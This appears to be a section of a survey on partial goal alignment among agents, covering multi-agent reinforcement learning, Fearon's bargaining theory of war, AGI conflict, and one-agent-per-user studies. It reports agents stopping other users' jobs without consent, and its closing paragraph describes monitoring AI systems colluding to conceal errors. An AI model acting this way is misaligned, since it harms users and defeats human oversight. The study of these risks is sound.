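In one task, four predators had to surround a prey on a grid of 100 squares. In a search over 34 training runs, the predators did best with weights of only 0.09 to 0.35 on the shared reward. They caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, less than half as many as with the strongest comparison method. In the other task, four agents each played one note at a time and had to produce a varied series of valid chords. The best weights on the shared reward were between 0.49 and 0.98, and the agents scored more than three times as much as agents with no individual preferences.

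### Better goals or easier learning?

These results might occur because partial alignment gives agents better incentives than full alignment, or only because it makes good behaviour easier to learn.

The Cleanup results suggest that agents that shared everything did worse because they had trouble learning. In typical runs, when the agents shared everything, two pickers collected a little over 700 apples each, or roughly 1,400 in total. When the agents were slightly selfish, four pickers collected about 600 each, or roughly 2,400 in total. Agents that shared everything would also have preferred the second arrangement, since it produced more apples overall, but they failed to find it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is much less to learn, agents that shared everything did find the best outcome, and no other weights could do better.

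Radke and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to a reward. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) explains why this gets harder as more agents share. Suppose each of six agents has a 10% chance of picking an apple at any moment. An agent that keeps its own rewards gets 1 when it picks an apple and nothing otherwise. If all six share equally, an agent's own apple adds only 1/6 to its reward, and when it picks nothing it is still rewarded 41% of the time. Its rewards therefore carry much less information about what it did. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) identifies the same problem in the common practice of rewarding agents for others' well-being.

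Radke and Tilbury also let agents adjust their own weights. Each agent had one learning process for its behaviour and a slower one that could shift its weights by 0.2 at a time. In preliminary tests in Cleanup, agents that began with poor weights moved to better ones and earned more reward as a group. Letting the weights vary makes sense because the best weights for learning may change as agents improve. However, these tests don't show whether agents would eventually do best by sharing everything.

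Durugkar and colleagues' results also fit the learning explanation. In the predator task, the shared reward came only at the end of an episode, whereas the individual rewards could guide an agent at every step. Three of the four preferences also came from strategies that could already catch the prey. But useful advice can't fully explain the benefit, because a preference for acting at random also helped when mixed with the shared reward, perhaps by encouraging agents to explore. The researchers checked whether preferences helped simply by narrowing the range of behaviour agents had to search, and concluded that this was not the reason.

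A more direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to start fully aligned agents in the better arrangement and see whether they kept to it. If they did, their goals would not be the problem.

Partial alignment can still be better in itself when it rules out bad equilibria. Selfish agents never get stuck on the expensive server, however well or badly they learn. Different preferences can also help agents take different roles. In Crawford's intersection example, two drivers with nothing to tell them apart succeed only half the time. Suppose that, in addition to 1 for success, driver 1 gets 1.1 for stopping and driver 2 gets 1.1 for going. Each bonus is more than a driver could gain by giving it up, so driver 1 always stops and driver 2 always goes. They now succeed every time, even though the correlation between their payoffs has fallen from 1 to 0.45. A traffic light would do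 the same without changing what the drivers want, so this example supports partial alignment only where agents have no such signal.

In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a similar case to argue for complementary preferences. Two self-driving cars that both prioritise speed may crash at a junction, and two that both prioritise safety may both wait. They do better if one leans towards speed and the other towards safety. In the paper's method, all agents share a team reward, but each also learns how much weight to give other objectives, such as efficiency or risk. The method rewards agents for choosing different weights.

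Wang and colleagues prove that differences between agents' preferences can speed up a team's improvement. The gain from one small learning step is at least the sum of the improvement from following the team reward directly, the effect of the agents' average preference, and a bonus that grows with the differences between their preferences. The proof assumes that each agent favours the objectives through which it can help the team more than other agents can. If both cars at the junction favoured the wrong objectives, their differences could slow the team's improvement.

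The theorem is about how fast a team improves, not how well it eventually does, so it supports the learning explanation. In experiments including simulated drones, the video game StarCraft and traffic control, the method improved both team performance and the balance between objectives. But agents with extra objectives also get extra feedback, so better results alone do not show that less aligned goals are better.

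### When only some agents are benevolent

All the agents in the credo experiments had the same weights. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead varied how many members of a group held a given value. They simulated a community of 25 language-model agents that worked in three factories, sent each other messages, and could give away resources or attack. Each agent needed about one unit of resources a day to survive, but the whole group would have produced only about 17 units a day if spread evenly across the factories at the start, so the agents' interests partly clashed from the beginning.

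The researchers used instructions to strengthen or remove one value at a time. Removing benevolence from every agent made the population collapse quickly, while strengthening it made the community more stable. Survival changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, and for most values the largest shifts came at around half.

A community can therefore depend heavily on a minority, and the average level of concern would not show this. The exact tipping points probably depend on the scarcity built into the simulation and on the model. The main experiments used GPT-4o, which is much less capable than current models. Benevolence also covers more than the weight an agent puts on other agents' rewards. An instruction to be benevolent may change whether an agent shares information, keeps promises or attacks, so we cannot infer from these results how large a share *s* each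 agent would need.

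## When different goals lead to conflict and when they do not

People often expect two agents to fight because their goals differ. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The agents' goals differ, so there is something over which they want opposite outcomes.
2. Because they want opposite outcomes, each would rather fight than accept any settlement the other would agree to.
3. Therefore they will fight.

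Two robots at a depot can have different goals without those goals conflicting, for example if one collects only fuel, the other collects only scrap metal, and neither gets in the other's way. Even agents that want exactly opposite things usually don't fight, because both lose something by fighting.

### A settlement that beats war for both sides

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when both could avoid the damage of fighting by agreeing on the result beforehand. Suppose states A and B both want as much as possible of a territory worth 1. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it. Fighting does 0.1 of damage to A and 0.2 to B, so A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war and B expects 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

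Now suppose they can agree to give A a share *x* and B the rest. A prefers this to war if *x* is above 0.5. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is above 0.2, or *x* is below 0.8. Both therefore prefer any *x* between 0.5 and 0.8 to war.

If A's chance of winning is *p* and the two states' costs of fighting are *c*_A and *c*_B, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*_A to *p* + *c*_B. Its width is the sum of the costs, here 0.3, because that is what the two states save by not fighting.

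The states have completely opposed preferences over how to divide the territory, since whatever one gains the other loses. But the payoffs from any division add up to 1, while the payoffs from war add up to only 0.7, so the game is mixed-motive once war is a possible outcome.

The costs of war are relative to the value of the territory. If the territory mattered ten times as much to both states and the damage from war stayed the same, the costs would be 0.01 and 0.02, and the range would shrink to between 0.59 and 0.62. Stronger opposition therefore reduces the room for a settlement but does not eliminate it.

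Fearon's result requires that the prize can be divided, that neither side likes to gamble with it, and that both sides recognise there is one true probability that A would win. He treats each state as a single agent that bears the losses from its own wars, and sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. The same problem could arise in a delegation game if an agent does not care about the losses of the person it acts for.

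### Why bargaining can still fail

If a better settlement exists, something must stop the two sides from reaching it. Fearon considers three possible causes: private information, inability to commit, and indivisible stakes.

Private information can make both sides too optimistic. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.9, while B thinks A's chance is 0.6. If A will not accept less than 0.8 and B will not concede more than 0.8, no settlement looks better than war to both. Rational agents with the same information should agree on the odds, so sharing what they know could solve this problem. But they may have reasons not to share it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them its army was better than they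 thought, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

A state may also not know how willing the other is to fight. Suppose A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A thinks there is a 70% chance that war would do 0.2 of damage to B and a 30% chance that it would do only 0.05. B would accept a demand for 0.65 in either case, but would accept a demand for 0.8 only if the damage would be 0.2. A gets 0.5 from war, so demanding 0.8 gives it an expected 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. A therefore does better by demanding 0.8, even with a 30% risk of war.

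B cannot remove this risk by saying that its costs are low, because it would say the same if they were high. This is an extreme case of how different interests limit honest communication between agents. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is a more convincing signal because it is costly, but it can also make war more likely.

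*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. In the paper's example, A makes the same demand whether or not war follows. The outcome depends on B's costs, which A cannot observe.

States can go to war because they cannot commit to keeping an agreement, even when neither has private information. Suppose the territory yields 1 every year, and both states value each year's yield at 90% of the previous year's, so the territory is worth 10 in total. A has a 0.3 chance of winning a war this year, but will have a 0.8 chance from next year on. The winner keeps the territory for good, and the costs of war are again 0.1 and 0.2.

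| B's choice | Value to B |
|---|---|
| **Attack now** | 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 = 6.8 |
| **Wait, and get everything this year** | 1 + 0.9 × 0.18 × 10 = 2.62 |

The 0.18 is B's yearly share once A is stronger, since A can then demand 0.82 and B would accept this rather than fight. B therefore attacks now, even though both states would prefer a permanent split that gave B 0.69 of the yield each year. Under that split, B would get 6.9, and A would get 3.1 instead of the 2.9 it expects from war. But A will have no reason to keep to it next year. Fearon stresses that B fears "the peace it will have to accept", not a later attack.

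A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. In the example with a single division of the territory, if A's chance of winning is 0.8 when it attacks first and 0.4 when B does, A needs a share above 0.7 to be willing to hold back. B will hold back only if A's share is below 0.6, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this alone causes many wars, and thinks it more often makes other problems worse by narrowing the bargaining range.

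Some stakes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. If A must get everything or nothing, neither result falls between 0.5 and 0.8. Fearon finds indivisibility a less convincing explanation for war, because states can compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. He mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Before the draw, both sides would prefer a lottery that gave A a 65% chance of the throne to war. But if B lost, it would have nothing and could still expect 0.2 from fighting. The lottery works only if the loser is bound by the result, so an indivisible stake can turn into a commitment problem.

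### Would advanced AI systems avoid these failures?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton and colleagues argue that intelligence is not enough to prevent conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AI systems with broadly human abilities or better). On the opposing view, sufficiently intelligent agents would never fight, because they would work out the likely result and divide the resources accordingly. Clifton and colleagues call a conflict costly if all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome, and ask why agents that maximise expected utility would end up in one.

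One reason for optimism is that an AI system might prove its intentions by letting another system inspect a copy of it, which no government can do. But the other system would need evidence that the copy was genuine. Competition in the early stages of development could also make it risky to adopt such methods, and there may be basic computational limits on how much one system can verify about another. Perfect disclosure and commitment would still not be enough to prevent coordination failures or stop agents that want conflict for its own sake.

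Earlier work showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it assumed that they had no other private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, lets such programs disclose private information conditionally, so neither has to reveal it without protection.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes that commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information. Even then, their demands may be incompatible. In the territorial dispute, A might commit to taking 0.7 of the territory while B commits to taking 0.4. Either demand alone would leave both better off than war, but together they add up to 1.1, more than the whole. The agents have to coordinate on one of many acceptable divisions, and binding commitments make a mistake harder to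 undo.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's causes to conflict between people and AGI, and argues that both private information and commitment problems are especially likely there. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and AI systems are hard to interpret. The capabilities may also grow quickly, which would put people in B's position in the example of the shifting balance of power. These arguments are theoretical, but they do not depend on the AI having goals especially hostile to people.

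### Unrelated goals and opposed interests

Agents can also conflict when their goals aren't opposed, because they may need the same things to achieve different ends. *Instrumental convergence* (Edouard Harris and Simon Suo, 2022) and an earlier article in the same series studied this with a simulated human and a simulated AI on a grid.

The first grid had three rows of three squares. Either agent could be on any square, even the same one, which gave 9 × 9 = 81 states. Each agent got a random reward between 0 and 1 in each state, so its reward depended on both agents' positions. The human first learned the best way to move while the AI moved at random. Harris and Suo then fixed the human's behaviour and trained the AI to maximize its own reward. They repeated this for many sets of rewards and averaged the reward each agent could expect from each state. This average measures how useful a state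 is to an agent across many possible goals.

When the agents always had identical rewards, they agreed on the value of each of the 81 states, so the correlation between their valuations was 1. The human did slightly better when the AI was in the centre and the human in a corner than when their positions were swapped, because the AI used its freedom of movement to benefit both.

When the agents' rewards were unrelated, the correlation between their valuations was about −0.5. The human did best in the centre with the AI in a corner, where the AI had the fewest possible moves. The AI also did best in the centre, but it was almost indifferent to where the human was. The two therefore conflicted mainly over how much freedom the AI had.

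A simpler example helps explain how this can happen even though the agents could not block each other. Suppose the human can move to either of two squares and the AI can move to only one. The human chooses the better of two random rewards, which averages 0.67. If the AI can also move to either of two squares and the human can't tell which it will choose, each of the human's moves is worth the average of two random rewards. The better of these averages only 0.62, so the human does worse because the AI is less predictable. If the AI announced its next move and kept to it, the human would average 0.67 in both cases. At least part of the opposition in such games therefore comes from a lack of information, which the agents might fix without changing their goals.

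Harris and Suo also mixed cases of identical rewards with cases of unrelated ones. The agents' valuations stayed negatively correlated until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. Harris and Suo warn that this threshold depends on how they mixed the cases.

Their follow-up used a maze with 31 open squares, giving 961 states. The agents' rewards were unrelated throughout. Short-sighted agents gave each step's reward 10% of the weight of the previous step's, and far-sighted agents gave it 99%. In some runs, the agents could not share a square, which left 930 states.

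| Correlation between valuations | Agents can share a square | Agents cannot share a square |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted agents** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted agents** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Banning the agents from sharing a square reduced opposition between short-sighted agents, because both now wanted to avoid being next to each other. But the ban increased opposition between far-sighted agents, because the AI could trap the human in a dead end. The AI did best in exactly the states where it was close enough to do this. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as the researchers made the agents more far-sighted.

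These results support the idea that unrelated goals can produce opposed interests, but they come from an unusual setting. The human learns nothing after the AI arrives, which Harris and Suo consider useful only as a model of an extreme case where AI learns far faster than people. Their method is of little use for studying more equal opponents or agents with incomplete information. Random rewards also give each agent strong preferences about where the other is, which a robot collecting fuel and one collecting scrap metal would not have. Harris and Suo add that reward correlation would be a poor measure of alignment in practice, because it can be high even if the AI's very best outcomes are among the human's worst.

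### The same goal without trust

A reader of the first article raised a case that the model could not cover. Suppose two agents want to build exactly the same house, but neither fully understands how the other thinks. Each might reason that its own survival and control of the materials make the house more likely to turn out right. Each then protects itself and gathers resources, and eventually the two fight over those resources, although their goals are identical. Harris replied that the model was of little help here because its AI knows everything relevant about the human's behaviour.

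For example, suppose the house is worth 1 to both agents if it is built correctly and 0 otherwise. Each thinks it has a 90% chance of building it correctly if it controls the materials, but that the other has only a 60% chance. If they fight for control, each has an even chance of winning, and the damage lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Each therefore expects more from fighting (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.65) than from giving way (0.6).

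Fearon's argument applies here as well. If the two agents toss a coin for control instead, each expects 0.75. They could also compare what they know about building houses. Their identical goal removes one motive for deception that two states dividing a territory would have, so neither gains by deceiving the other as long as both know they share the goal. If each suspects that the other secretly wants a different house, they lose this reassurance and some of the benefit of having the same goal.

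### Do states with similar preferences fight less?

Political scientists have tried to measure how similar states' preferences are and to test whether similar states fight less. Since they cannot observe preferences directly, they usually infer them from alliances or from votes in the United Nations General Assembly. In 1999, Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter introduced a measure called *S*, which compares two states' ties to every state in a list:

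*S* = 1 − 2 × (sum of the differences) / (largest possible sum of differences).

*S* ranges from −1 for completely different ties to 1 for identical ones. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) reproduces the data that Signorino and Ritter used for Germany and Russia in 1914. The data cover 20 European states, with ties scored from 0 for no alliance to 3 for a defence pact. The differences add up to 18 out of a possible 60, so *S* is 0.4, which suggests that the two countries had fairly similar preferences in the year they went to war. The score is this high largely because neither country had an alliance with 13 of the 20 states. Weighting each state by its share of Europe's power lowers *S* to −0.46.

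In *Choice or Circumstance?*, Häge (2011) objects that weighting by power throws away most of the information, because a few large states dominate the result. He recommends correcting for agreement that would occur by chance:

1 − (observed share of differences) / (share expected by chance).

In *S*, the expected share is always one half. Two older statistics, Scott's π and Cohen's κ, estimate it from how many ties the states have. Scott's π assumes that both states are equally inclined to form ties, while Cohen's κ allows their inclinations to differ. In each of Häge's examples below, the two states differ on 40% of their possible alliances.

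| Alliances | *S* | Scott's π | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each state has ties with half of the states** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Each has ties with 20%, and they share none** | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **One has ties with 30% and the other with 70%** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

In the second case, *S* is positive even though the two states' alliances differ as much as their small number allows. The same flaw made Britain appear closer to China than to the United States throughout the Cold War, while the corrected measures make it appear closer to the United States.

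The choice of measure also affects what we conclude about war. Häge repeated part of Erik Gartzke's 2007 study of peace and capitalism, using UN votes to measure similarity. With *S*, states with more similar votes were significantly more likely to start a war with each other, the opposite of what Gartzke's theory predicts. With either corrected measure, similarity had no statistically significant effect. Sharing a border strongly predicted war in every version, at least among poorer states.

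The result is a reason not to treat a similarity score as a forecast of peace, but it does not show that preferences are irrelevant to war. Wars are rare, so effects are hard to detect, and votes on UN resolutions may reveal little about a dispute over a particular border. They also can't show whether two governments trust each other to keep an agreement.

Alliances may be an even worse guide to whether states have similar goals. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* points out that about 35% of alliances include a promise of defence, while 56% include a promise not to attack each other. States often make the second kind of promise because they do not get on. For example, the League of the Three Emperors joined Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1873, seven years after the last two had fought a war.

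The issues in UN votes change from year to year, so two states may vote alike more often only because the Assembly is discussing other things. In 2017, Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten dealt with this by estimating each state's position on a single scale. They used resolutions that came up repeatedly to separate changes in states' positions from changes in the agenda. This makes comparisons over time more reliable, but a single scale cannot capture every issue on which two states might clash. Researchers are also still revising the older approach. *Downloadable Dyadic Foreign Policy Similarity Data Sets* includes a chance-corrected version of *S* that Benati and Capurri published in 2026.

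### One agent for each person

Differences between people's goals can also cause losses when nobody fights. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving a whole group to teams of agents that each served one person. The people's requests competed for a limited resource but left room for useful compromises.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers needed to get corrections into shared software before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving routine patients to other times. The table shows the results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could communicate. The first two rows show the share of the best possible value that the team achieved, and the last row shows how often an urgent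 patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Software deadline** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic** | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. One person in each group had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent met that request about twice as often as a team did.

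With the shared budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. This interference does not explain the teams' poor results, because runs with it usually produced more value overall than other runs of the same scenario. Inactivity was a bigger problem. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

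Failures in the group bookings were often due to timing. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but the message had reached it before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that an agent had to read its messages before ordering. Opus 5 teams then met the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun unchanged. Putting one agent in charge of ordering made little difference here, although a team leader helped considerably with the computing budget.

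Communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could only leave notes in patients' records scored 81.0%, while agents that could also message each other scored 69.5%. Clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised the messaging teams' score from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than the single agent's 84.3%.

Each agent still served its own user after these changes, which means that much of the loss did not come from an unavoidable clash of interests. The study does not show exactly how much came from differing goals, because it did not include teams of separate agents that all served the same people. A single agent also sees everyone's requests, which is an advantage whatever the goals are. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams with a common goal can also do worse than a single agent.

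Whether agents conflict also depends on how much of the resource there is. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), AI agents decided independently whether to use a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there were. More sophisticated agents sometimes overloaded it less and sometimes more, depending on the capacity per agent. When there was plenty for everyone, overload almost disappeared.

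### Agreement at other people's expense

Avoiding conflict is not always good for everyone. The two suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma would both gain if they both kept silent, but their victims might prefer them to confess. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion, or undesirable cooperation between AI systems, as a separate danger from miscoordination and conflict. Collusion can occur because the agents' interests align well with one another's but not with those of people outside the group.

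In the earlier example of Cournot competition, the two firms produce less and the price rises as each firm gives more weight to the other's profit. Customers gain the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay.

| Share of profit each firm gives the other | Total output | Firms' joint profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
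| **A quarter** | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0.420 |
| **Half** | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

When each firm gives half of its profit to the other, their collective alignment is 1. The firms gain 0.028 compared with selfish competition, but their customers lose 0.097. The alignment score does not reflect this loss because it covers only the two firms. Adding the customers to the group would reveal the conflict.

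The same problem could affect AI systems that check each other's work. A company that uses one system to report another's mistakes does not want the two to share a goal of hiding them. If they do, blocking messages between them may not be enough to stop them from cooperating. In Sinishaw and colleagues' experiments, copies of a model often made matching choices without communicating. A similar ability could help a checker and the system it checks settle on the same way of concealing an error.
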